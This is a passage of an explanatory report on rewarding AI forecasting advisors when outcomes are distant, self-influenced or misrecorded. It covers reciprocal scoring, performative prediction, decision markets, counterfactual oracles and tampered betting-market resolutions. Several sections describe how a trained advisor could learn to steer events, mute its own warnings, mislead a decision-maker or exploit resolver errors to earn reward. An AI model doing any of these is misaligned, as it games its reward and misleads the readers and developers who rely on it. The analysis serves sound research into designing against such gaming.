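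Temporal difference learning is a way to make a model more capable. Recursive forecasting aims to get honest effort from a model that is already capable, so Arun hopes the method might work fairly well before any training, as long as the model understands how the developer will reward it.

Errors can build up along the chain. If the model simply isn't good at forecasting elections, this affects the last forecast and the earlier ones inherit it once. But if it has a habit of leaning towards optimistic answers, it may add a little optimism every month and expect its later answers to do the same. Arun models this as a bonus for higher forecasts on top of the expected reward. Let m be the honest forecast, p the reported one and b the strength of the bonus. Under the Brier score, the best report is

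p = m + b/2,

so the bias adds the same amount each time. If that is 2 percentage points, the August forecast ends up 6 points too high, and a monthly chain lasting two years would end up 48 points too high. Under the log score, the best report satisfies

p = m + b p(1 − p),

which multiplies a small probability by about 1/(1 − b) at each step. An increase of a tenth per month would turn 1% into about 3% within a year.

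Training should correct this, because if a model is too optimistic in August, its September answers will be lower than it predicted. But detecting a small bias takes many questions. If forecasts typically move by 17 points from one month to the next, as in the polling example, an average error of 2 points reaches two standard errors only after about 300 independent questions.

Arun limits the proposal to cases where the developer keeps control of the reward until the end and has a trustworthy record of the outcome, and where the forecast does not substantially affect what happens. The model also has to believe the developer's promise of later rewards. If it suspects that it is only being tested and will never receive them, it may go back to writing whatever looks good. Developers therefore need a track record of keeping their commitments to AI systems.

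The remaining condition is a problem for training advisors. Arun warns against using the forecasts as a target for training another system, because that system could learn to tamper with what the forecasts are about. An advisor rewarded when its readers agree with a recursive forecast would be such a system. The advisor would have less influence over the target if the forecaster never read its pages. If the target were the reader's own forecast a month later, the advisor could earn steady rewards by repeating the same false story, because only its last page would be scored against the actual outcome.

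Nobody appears to have tested recursive forecasting yet. It also shortens only the wait for each reward, and the developer still has to wait until November to learn whether the chain of forecasts matched the actual outcome.

### Reciprocal scoring

If there is no outcome, one option is to score forecasters against each other. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and paying each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. Karger and colleagues point out in a later proposal that forecasters could learn within days how well they had predicted another team's 25-year forecast of engineered pandemics.

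The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a contest in which people win by choosing the faces they expect others to choose, so nobody has to consider which face is prettiest. Reciprocal scoring is supposed to avoid this problem because each forecaster believes the others are skilled and trying to be right, so a forecaster's own best estimate is also the best guess at what the others will estimate.

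The 2021 paper illustrates the danger with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they all give the same answer. They could say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If all three choose the same number, even 0, none of them can gain by changing it. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person will do the careful work regardless, and expect such work to lead everyone who does it to the same answer, their only good strategy is to do it too.

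A forecaster may still report something she doesn't believe. In the paper's model, her best forecast is a weighted average of her own estimate of the truth and the forecast she expects from the others. Suppose she thinks the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 20%, and gives the prize four times as much weight as the truth. Her best forecast is then (10% + 4 × 20%) / 5 = 18%. The organisers rely on her having no reason to expect such a skilled group to be biased.

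She may also ignore information that only she has. If she has read an untranslated article that nobody on the other team has seen, using it will move her forecast further from theirs. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each person has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.5% in a team of 50, compared with 35% in a team of ten. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers would have to keep the teams anonymous.

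An experiment in June 2021 compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring. After exclusions, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as oil prices and Covid cases. The Brier group competed for prizes based on the Brier score, the reciprocal group competed for prizes based on matching a panel of superforecasters, and the control group had no incentive to be accurate. Median scores on the main measure, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the Brier group did somewhat better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

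This is good evidence that people will work as hard to match skilled forecasters as to match the truth. But it doesn't test whether two teams would both settle on the same low-effort answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, points out that participants predicted a separate panel's forecasts, not each other's. The panel's members were competing to predict real outcomes accurately, so their forecasts were tied to the truth in a way that forecasts about 2045 couldn't be.

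In a second study, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under various policies if the government introduced them immediately. Such questions can never resolve, because most of the policies were never introduced that way. The teams' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues consider their recommendations sound in hindsight. Agreement alone would be weak evidence that the recommendations were sound, because the teams were paid for agreeing.

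The penalty for private information is especially damaging for an advisor, because a good advisor tells readers things that other people don't know. Suppose a skilled panel puts the chance that the port will lose its first place at 20%, and the advisor has found evidence that justifies 40%. If a reader starts at 20% and moves to 40% after accepting the evidence, the advisor loses 0.04 when the panel's forecast replaces the outcome. The developer could show the page to the panel as well, but then an advisor that fools everyone gets a full reward. Giving the panel an opposing page and time to check the claims would make this harder, and would turn reciprocal scoring into a form of debate with the panel as judge.

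In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues recommend pairing each long-range question with a reciprocal one, to see how closely the two kinds of score agree once the outcomes are known. They expect forecasts made for reciprocal scores to lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon grows, because people who get quick feedback should feel more accountable. This is still a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that no one yet knows how quickly the connection between early signs and distant events weakens.

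### Does the skill carry over?

Questions in long-range strategy and philosophy have few outcomes to check answers against, or none, so this kind of training helps there only if skills learned on other subjects carry over. In the comments on Davidson's proposal to learn which arguments mislead people, Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, doubts that they do. Developers can't practise on philosophy itself, because there is no agreed list of true and false philosophical statements with which to test persuasion techniques, and it isn't even clear what counts as a good argument. Some ways of deceiving people may work only in philosophy, and practice on other subjects wouldn't reveal them.

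Finnveden replies that the alternative is worse. Without feedback, developers would probably teach AI systems to imitate human reasoning or to produce arguments that people like. One of the few plausible ways he sees to do better is to find habits of thought that work where answers are available and apply them where they aren't. He adds that human philosophy may depend on the same kind of transfer, since evolution selected people for practical success, yet they are much better at philosophy than their ape ancestors were.

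Dai accepts that the method could help, but also finds it plausible that philosophical thinking involves something distinct from reasoning about facts. The evolutionary argument doesn't settle this. It shows that practical selection produced some philosophical ability, but nobody can grade philosophy, so we can't tell how much is missing. That selection was also very broad, and an advisor trained on questions about strikes and elections might learn much narrower skills.

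Finnveden's preference for lessons that people can read gives his side a better answer than the comparison with apes, because people can judge whether such a lesson applies to another field, which they can't do for a skill stored only in a model's weights. For example, if researchers find that arguments from analogy tend to mislead forecasters, a philosopher can ask why. The lesson should apply to ethics too if the forecasters chose whichever past case came to mind first, but probably not if the analogies failed because economies change quickly.

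So far, researchers have measured transfer from one kind of question to another only on short-term forecasts, and only in models that forecast for themselves. In Turtel and colleagues' *Future-as-Label*, training on machine-written questions improved the Brier score more on Metaculus questions than on new machine-written ones, perhaps because the press covers Metaculus topics more thoroughly. In *FutureWorld*, models trained only on yes/no questions also improved on multiple-choice and numerical ones over five days of tests.

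*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* has more varied results. Forecasting practice made the model better calibrated on tests of factual knowledge and on hard science questions, which suggests that recognising one's own uncertainty is a fairly general skill. But training on open-ended questions alone didn't help with yes/no questions from Metaculus, so the researchers had to add some yes/no questions to the training. Moving from news to philosophy could certainly block transfer too, since even a change of question format can.

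The same paper comes closest to testing a longer horizon, by checking whether the model's forecasts up to 2028 were consistent with each other. For example, giving a strike a 60% chance by 2027 but only 50% by 2028 is inconsistent. One measure of inconsistency, based on what a bettor could earn from it, improved by 44%, and another by 19%. Earlier research found that consistent models also tend to forecast well, but a perfectly consistent model can still be wrong about 2028.

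A more direct test would be to train an advisor on questions that resolve within a month and then measure how much it helps readers with questions one, two and five years ahead. With live questions this would take five years. Past-casting could shorten it to weeks if Finnveden's models without recent knowledge existed, although surrogates would have to stand in for human readers. If the benefit persisted at longer horizons, we would have some reason to trust the advisor on questions about 2036. The nearest equivalent for philosophy, the subject Dai asked about, would be to test the advisor on subjects less and less like those it was trained on, but none of these tests would cover philosophy itself.

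## What happens when the advice changes the outcome?

An outcome is a poor test of advice if the advice helped bring it about, even when the outcome arrives on time. The algebra behind the improvement reward uses the same true probability p for both forecasts, which assumes that the event is as likely after the advice as before it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, in an early paper on scoring forecasts.

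People want advice so they can act on it, but acting on a forecast doesn't always affect the event. A shipping manager who expects a strike and reroutes cargo reduces the losses from the strike without making it less likely. However, what the port's employers and the union believe about a strike can change whether it happens.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose the employers read the advisor's page, and the more they expect a strike, the more they offer the union. If their forecast is q, let the chance of a strike be 0.9 − 0.8q. At their baseline forecast of 40%, the chance is 58%. A page that persuades them to expect a strike with 90% probability cuts the actual chance to 18%. For this very useful warning, the advisor's average reward is

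(0.4 − 0.18)² − (0.9 − 0.18)² = −0.47.

A milder page that moves the employers' forecast to 50% earns an average reward of 0.01 and leaves the chance of a strike at 50%. Training on this reward would teach the advisor to tone down its most useful warnings.

The 90% forecast is *self-defeating* because people's response to it makes it wrong. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which reduces cases. In medicine, preventing the predicted outcome is often the purpose of forecasting. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review, notes that doctors predict a patient's risk of a condition to prevent it.

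A *self-fulfilling forecast* comes true because people acted on it. In a story by Arun, several AI companies ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will stay cautious for the next six months. The system predicts that most will speed up. Each company decides it can't risk falling behind, so they all speed up. The forecast gets an excellent score, but the companies might have stayed cautious if the forecast had been different. Arun adds that this risk applies to any forecasting scheme, not just recursive forecasting.

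### A bank run

A bank can fail because its depositors expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Let q be a public forecast that all of them believe, and let the chance of failure be 0.1 + 0.8q. The only forecast that matches its own effect is 50%, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The expected Brier score of a forecast q works out as

0.1 + 0.6q(1 − q),

which is highest, and therefore worst, at exactly 50%.

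| Public forecast | Actual chance of failure | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Average improvement reward if depositors start at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.63 |

A forecaster scored only on the Brier score does best by giving a forecast that pushes the bank towards either safety or failure, and both score equally well. Each forecast is wrong by 10 percentage points but scores better than the accurate one because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

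The improvement reward still gives the advisor a reason to influence the outcome. Subtracting the baseline's score cancels the p(1 − p) term that makes predictable events attractive, but the advisor now gains by making the baseline wrong. If calm depositors initially put the chance of a bank run at 10%, the advisor earns most by starting one. Taking the baseline from people who never saw the advice doesn't help, because their forecasts are scored against the same outcome.

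Most advice has much less influence than this. Suppose the self-matching forecast of a strike is 70%, and each 10-point rise in the public forecast makes a strike 2 points more likely. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is then about 77%, while the actual chance is 71%. Exaggerating improves the expected score by only 0.003, so an advisor might take a long time to learn to do it. If each 10-point rise instead makes a strike 3 points more likely, the best-scoring forecast is 85% and the actual chance is 74.5%.

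### Performative prediction

According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that at least one forecast will still be correct after people react to it, as long as the outcome doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes.

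With jumps, there may be no such forecast. Boeken and colleagues imagine a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. If distancing always works and an outbreak is otherwise certain, every possible forecast is wrong. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can still achieve a statistical form of accuracy, however their forecasts influence events. But he also finds that such forecasts are often undesirable, as in Arun's story about the AI companies.

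In 2020, Perdomo and co-authors introduced the term *performative prediction* for predictions that influence what they predict. They distinguished between a *performatively stable* prediction, which no other prediction would beat on the outcomes it causes, and a *performatively optimal* one, which scores best when each prediction is judged on the outcomes it would itself cause. In the bank example, 50% is stable, while 0% and 100% are optimal. A forecaster that kept reporting the latest failure rate among many such banks would move from 20% to 26%, 31%, 35% and eventually the stable forecast of 50%.

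Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that no strictly proper scoring rule always gives the self-matching forecast the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never the self-matching one. For yes/no questions under the Brier score, they also prove that the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most half the strength of the influence. If a 10-point rise in the forecast adds 2 points to the true chance, the strength is 0.2, so the error is at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

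For yes/no questions, a scoring rule can make this error as small as the developer likes, but only by penalising misstatements much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. To keep the error below one point in the bank example, Oesterheld and colleagues' rule would have to penalise a small misstatement near 67% about 800 times as heavily as one near 50%. An AI trained this way might learn very little about probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more possible outcomes.

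Even a forecaster who gives only accurate forecasts may have several to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues describe another bank, for which a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate once its own effect is counted. The expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better, so the forecaster is rewarded more for either extreme than for 60%, and equally for forecasts that lead to a probable rescue and a probable collapse.

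### Would training teach an advisor to do this?

The answer depends partly on the training method. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that training tends to lead to self-matching forecasts if it adjusts a stated probability directly and treats each observed outcome as given. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO try different outputs and reinforce those with high rewards, which leads towards the performatively optimal forecast. Most methods for training an advisor would also be of this kind, because the advisor's output is a page of text rather than a number.

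GRPO's comparison within groups could protect against this by accident. Suppose eight pages about the bank each go to an eighth of the depositors, and seven of them lead to forecasts of 50%. If the eighth page leads to a forecast of 100%, it raises the chance of failure only to 55%, and its expected Brier score is 0.20 worse than the others'. All eight pages share one outcome, so making that outcome more predictable gives no page an advantage over the others. The protection disappears if the developer instead compares pages about different banks, each sent to all of its bank's depositors.

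Training on past events also removes the direct incentive to steer events, since advice can't change what has already happened. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a model could still end up steering them. It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Developers or customers might keep choosing the models with the best records, some of which did well because they influenced events. Or a model trained only on historical data might pursue high scores by other means once it knows that people are acting on its forecasts.

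Recent experiments with language models offer only analogies to this problem. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) describes a game in which taking part is worth more when others take part too. The models forecast how many would participate at a given price. In the textbook equilibrium, everyone makes the same forecast, and acting on it makes it come true. The models didn't reach this equilibrium, even when they could see the results of earlier rounds. This suggests that advisors may also struggle to make forecasts that are still accurate after people respond to them, since they would have to anticipate that response.

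In *Machine Spirits* (2026), language models traded in simulated asset markets, where their price predictions helped determine the actual prices. The models' predictions moved closer to each other as each new price was announced, even when different models traded together. Neither experiment rewarded a model for improving a person's forecast, so they can't show whether an advisor would learn to steer events.

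### Forecasts for each option

An advisor can avoid predicting its reader's decision by giving a separate forecast for each possible decision. It might tell the employers that the chance of a strike is 20% if they raise their offer by 5% and 70% if they don't. If they raise it and there is no strike, the developer scores only the 20% forecast, so the warning no longer counts as an error. Climate scientists make such *conditional forecasts* when they project temperatures under different levels of pollution.

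Boeken and colleagues prove that conditional forecasting works when the forecast can affect the event only through the condition. If union members also read the forecast and become angrier, it affects the event in a way that conditioning on the employers' offer doesn't capture. The conditions may also be too broad. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to go to, and the forecaster can still influence what the professor orders there. More detailed options reduce this influence but require many more forecasts.

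Conditional forecasts create a new opportunity for manipulation because only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked. Researchers have studied this problem in *decision markets*, where people forecast what would happen under each policy and a decision-maker uses the forecasts to choose a policy. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) credits the term to Hanson.

Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. In shipping terms, suppose a cargo has a 50% chance of arriving on time by route A and a 25% chance by route B. If the advisor reports both chances honestly, the manager picks A and the advisor's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the advisor falsely gives A a 20% chance, the manager picks B, which halves the chance of an on-time delivery. The advisor's expected score nevertheless improves to 0.19, because B's outcome is easier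 to predict. The false forecast for A is never tested because the cargo doesn't take that route.

The improvement reward doesn't prevent this either. If the manager starts at 50% for both routes, an honest advisor earns nothing when the manager picks A, because the baseline for A was already right. An advisor who steers the manager to B earns 0.0625, because the baseline for B was too high.

In a 2011 paper, Chen and colleagues proposed solving this by choosing at random, with some chance of picking every option. Suppose the manager takes the route with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other route 5% of the time. The developer divides each score by the probability of the choice that was made, so a score for the rarer choice is multiplied by 20. Both forecasts then count fully toward the advisor's expected score, whichever route the manager favors. The expected penalty is 0.44 for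 honest forecasts and 0.53 if the advisor lies about A.

This lowers the manager's on-time delivery rate by 1.25 percentage points, and the occasional score multiplied by 20 makes the reward much noisier. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to choosing a terrible option at random, and that making its probability tiny requires a huge amount of training data. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests instead scoring forecasts of something that can be observed for every option, whichever one is chosen. The shipping manager could use the delays of other companies' ships on both routes, though these may not match the delays of the manager's own cargo.

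Hudson's own solution is to score each of two or more competing forecasters by how much it beats the others' average. If one steers the manager to a route that is easier to forecast, the others benefit equally, so it gains nothing. In a test, small neural networks made the forecasts and a simulated decision-maker used them to choose among eight actions. Ordinary training made the forecasts more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all actions. Training with competition avoided this and could undo manipulation that a network had already learned. The main theorems assume all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson didn't test language models or human readers.

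A developer could also reward the advisor for the result itself, such as an on-time delivery. This removes the reason to recommend the worse route, but the developer has to put a value on every possible result, and the advisor can misstate the probabilities as long as the manager still makes the right choice. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small reward for accuracy corrects the probabilities for the chosen option. The accuracy reward must be smaller than the difference in value between the options, so that the advisor never gains by changing the manager's decision.

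They also propose scoring only the forecast's error, without the p(1 − p) term that makes predictable events attractive. In the bank example, the accurate 50% forecast would then have a penalty of zero, and the extreme forecasts would have a penalty of 0.01. Estimating the error separately requires at least two outcomes from the same situation with the same forecast, and a precise estimate usually requires many more. This may be possible for thousands of similar loans, but not for the dockworkers' contract, which expires only once.

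### Scoring advice that nobody acted on

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose preventing an AI's answers from influencing the outcomes used to score it. They were worried that an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, might use its answers to manipulate people. With a small probability, their system hides an answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the AI automatically. Otherwise, people read the answer and the AI gets no reward. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. They call this a *counterfactual oracle*.

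For warnings, it is often right to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The employers would learn that the chance of a strike is 58% if they carry on as they are, and the advisor would lose no reward if they then prevented it. For self-fulfilling events, such a forecast will be wrong once it is published. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies, where publishing a prediction raised the actual profit. A company that would have made 6 without a prediction made 7.8 after the network predicted 6, and only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true once published. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

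Applying this to an advisor requires a change, because the improvement reward depends on someone reading the page. The developer could show hidden pages only to a surrogate reader, or to people who have no connection with the port and agree not to share the pages. The reward would then still include the advisor's influence on those readers' forecasts, but not its influence on the strike.

If the developer hides 5% of the pages, it takes about 13,800 pages to get the 690 scored questions needed in the earlier example of an experienced reader. Each hidden page may also be a warning that the employers needed. Asking a second advisor doesn't solve this, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the AI only imagines that its answers stay hidden while it plans. This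 wouldn't withhold any real warnings, but the developer would have to rely on the AI's model of what would have happened.

### Training on events that readers can't affect

It is much easier to train the advisor only on events outside its readers' control, such as past events, the weather, and elections in countries where none of the readers live. Short horizons also help because they leave people less time to react. Boeken and colleagues mention a Covid forecasting project that kept to short-term forecasts partly for this reason. The shipping manager's questions about strikes mostly qualify too, as long as the employers and the union don't see the advice.

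Whether readers can affect an event also depends on how many there are. A few hundred paid readers can't cause a bank run, so a test with them would show no influence. If millions of depositors later use the same advisor, its forecasts could change the bank's chance of failing, and a good record from training would no longer show that the forecasts are accurate.

A developer could look for such effects by publishing advice on a random half of similar events and comparing how often the events happen with and without it. If warnings cut the chance of a strike from 58% to 18%, the difference would reach two standard errors with about ten disputes in each half. If warnings cut the chance by 2 points, to 56%, the developer would need about 4,900 disputes in each half.

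## How can the recorded outcome be wrong or tampered with?

The advisor's reward depends on what someone recorded about an event, and that record can be wrong even when the advice has no effect on the event. In the strike example, there are six steps between what happens at the port and the reward.

| Step | In the strike example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The dockworkers walk out on 20 June | The advice, or someone with money at stake, changes what happens |
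| Source | The port authority confirms the stoppage | Its report is late, mistaken, revised or forged |
| Rules | A stoppage of at least a day counts as a strike | The wording doesn't cover what happened |
| Resolver | A person or an AI system applies the rules to the report | The resolver misreads the report or wants a particular answer |
| Stored label | The developer's database holds a 1 for yes | Nobody changes it when the source issues a correction |
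| Score | A formula turns the label and the two forecasts into a reward | The formula favours something other than accuracy |

Failures at the last five steps leave the event as it was but change what the advisor learns from it.

### Honest mistakes

An ambiguous rule often looks clear until something happens that its author didn't foresee. On Polymarket, people bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any of it by 31 May 2026. According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), the company sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. Traders then argued about whether a sale in May counted if nobody outside the company could confirm it until June. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a larger dispute from the same month, over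 whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" peace the contract required.

The strike question has a similar gap. If the dockworkers had walked out late on 29 June and stayed out for two days, the rules wouldn't have settled whether a stoppage of at least a day took place before 30 June.

Sources can also change their figures. In 2002, the US energy company Enron drastically revised its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that many databases no longer hold the original numbers. Someone who uses such a database to resolve an old question about Enron may get a different answer from someone who resolved it at the time. The later figure is closer to the truth, but the question may have been about what the company would announce. The rules therefore need to specify which version of a statistic to use, as well as its publisher.

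Some sources never publish the figure needed to resolve a question. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and resolve them the following January. An expert forecaster then carefully resolved a random 100 of them and concluded that three should have been cancelled. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two didn't publish the necessary information. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 4% of their questions need cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus in the past.

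The same check gives an error rate for AI resolvers. Three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and a fourth, built on Claude Opus 4.5, stepped in when the three didn't all agree. Four of the 100 labels were wrong. One yes and one no should have been reversed, and the agents had answered two questions that they should have cancelled. Bosse and colleagues put the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They work for FutureSearch, which built the system, although they hired the expert for the check.

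The agents had trouble with web forms, data that loads only after a click, and long PDFs. They also tended to treat an absence of news as proof that nothing had happened. That is reasonable for a US attack on Greenland, which everyone would hear about, but it failed for a question about whether the US sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list.

Using several agents doesn't catch the mistakes they share. The three Gemini agents agreed on 91% of the questions, so the Claude agent never checked those. On their own, the Gemini agents wouldn't have cancelled any questions. A person took 13 minutes on average to resolve a question carefully, so resolving the whole set this way would take about 325 hours.

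### What wrong labels do to the reward

Suppose the resolver reverses a fraction ε of the labels at random. If the event's true chance is p, the chance that the record shows a yes is

r = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

The developer scores forecasts against the record, so the advisor does best when the reader's forecast equals r, the probability that the event is recorded as having happened. If 5% of labels are wrong, the best-scoring forecast for a 95% event is 90.5%, which worsens the reader's expected Brier score by only 0.002. But the best-scoring forecast for a 1% event is 5.9%, nearly six times the true chance, which matters a lot if the event is a disaster.

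A developer who knows the error rate can correct for random reversals. The improvement reward for a reader who moves from q₀ to q₁ equals

(q₁ − q₀)(2y − q₀ − q₁),

where y is the recorded outcome. Since y isn't squared in this formula, replacing it with (y − ε)/(1 − 2ε) makes the average reward correct again. At an error rate of 5%, a recorded yes then counts as about 1.056 and a recorded no as about −0.056. The correction is only as good as the estimate of the error rate. If the developer assumes 5% and the true rate could be anywhere in Bosse and colleagues' interval, the best-scoring forecast for a 95% event could still be anywhere from about 90% to 98%.

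Errors that the advisor can predict do more harm, because it can earn a reward by predicting them. Suppose the true chance of a strike is 60% at every port, but one port in six is so small that the resolver misses half of its strikes and records a no. As before, 5% of all labels are wrong, but at the small ports the record shows a strike only 30% of the time. An advisor that moves a reader's forecast for a small port from the correct 60% to 30% earns 0.09, the same as for moving a forecast from 40% to a true 70%.

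The reader would also believe that small ports rarely have strikes. Averaged over all the ports, the loss in accuracy is 0.015. If the same number of errors had been random, the best-scoring forecast would have been 59% for every port and the loss only 0.0001. The reward does not distinguish skill at forecasting strikes from skill at forecasting what the resolver will record.

Cancelling the missed cases instead of recording a no would reduce the bias but not remove it. Of every 100 outcomes at the small ports, 30 would be recorded strikes, 40 would be months without a strike and 30 would be cancelled, so strikes would make up 43% of what remained. Cancellation leaves the reward unbiased only if it is equally likely after a yes and after a no. *FutureWorld* discarded every question it couldn't answer in time, so its rewards could have this bias if one kind of outcome tends to be reported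 later.

Even a correct label can produce a bad reward if the formula is wrong. Sempere and Lawsen found an example on Good Judgment Open and related forecasting platforms, which averaged each person's Brier score over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves no. If the event happens, the first two weeks are the question's whole life and count in full. If it doesn't, they count for only 2 weeks out of 52. Someone who forecasts q for those two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected score of

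0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²,

which is lowest, and therefore best, at q = 74%.

The strike question could have the same flaw, because a walkout ends the question early. Sempere and Lawsen propose fixing this by weighting each period by the question's planned length instead of its actual length.

Some developers also use a market price as the baseline or in place of an outcome that hasn't arrived yet, and people can move prices. Sempere and Lawsen describe a fake 2017 poll that showed the singer Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents. The poll's makers denied wanting to move the market. If 78% was right and a developer had used 63% as the baseline, an advisor could have earned 0.0225 just by telling its reader the previous day's price.

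### Interference with the source

Betting gives people a financial reason to interfere with records. None of the following cases involved an AI advisor, but developers such as Turtel and colleagues train forecasters on questions from the same markets.

Polymarket used to settle bets on the daily high temperature in Paris with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On 15 April 2026, the temperature there peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. A similar jump had set the day's high on 6 April. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) adds that no neighbouring station recorded anything comparable. People bet about $1.4 million on the two days, more than twice the usual amount, and one trader made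 over $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the high on 15 April.

Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the data, inspected the station and filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. Two meteorologists told French television that natural causes could hardly explain the readings. This is strong evidence that the measurement was wrong, but it doesn't establish who was responsible. The exact cause was still unconfirmed in April, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026). The widely repeated story about a battery-powered hairdryer came from speculation on a weather forum.

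Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget on 19 April and didn't reverse the payouts. A developer who had copied its results for training would still have two labels that are probably false.

In another case, the source has admitted a false entry. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine that Polymarket uses to settle bets. In November 2025, people had put $1.3 million into a bet on whether Russia would take the town of Myrnohrad. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the map showed a Russian advance shortly before the bet settled, and that the advance disappeared afterwards. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that Ukraine was still fighting for the town when the bet paid out,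 at a profit of up to 33,000%.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time. 404 Media gives an earlier time, 10:48 UTC on 15 November. The statement doesn't mention betting, and nobody has publicly established the reason for the edit. ISW removed one researcher's name from its website on 18 November. A source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him, but ISW didn't confirm this. ISW has since started marking on the map when the day's changes are final, and it objects to any use of its maps to settle bets.

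The third case involved pressure on a journalist. Polymarket users had bet on whether an Iranian missile would strike Israel on 10 March 2026, under rules that excluded intercepted missiles. Emanuel Fabian of the Times of Israel reported that a missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. People who had bet on "no" insisted that only debris from an interception had landed there.

In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes how polite requests to correct his report turned into threats. Someone forged an email in which he appeared to accept the correction. A bettor offered one of his colleagues a share of the winnings for changing Fabian's mind, and a man calling himself Haim threatened Fabian's life over a supposed loss of $900,000. Fabian left his report unchanged and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned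 the accounts involved.

The Washington Post reviewed some of the messages, so Fabian's account isn't the only evidence of harassment. What hit the ground is less certain. Fabian says the Israeli military confirmed it was a warhead, and the size of the explosion supports him, but the military didn't mention a strike in its daily report. In the Post's article, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), Fabian admits he considered changing the report because the detail hardly mattered to anyone else. Other sources may give in to pressure more easily, particularly on details they have no reason to defend.

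About $200,000 was at stake when the day ended. People bet another $7 million while the dispute continued. By then, any missile would already have landed, so they were betting on how someone would classify what had happened.

### Resolvers with a stake

That decision was up to holders of a cryptocurrency token. Polymarket sends disputed results to UMA, a system in which anyone can challenge a proposed answer. After two challenges, token holders vote, and those with more tokens have more votes.

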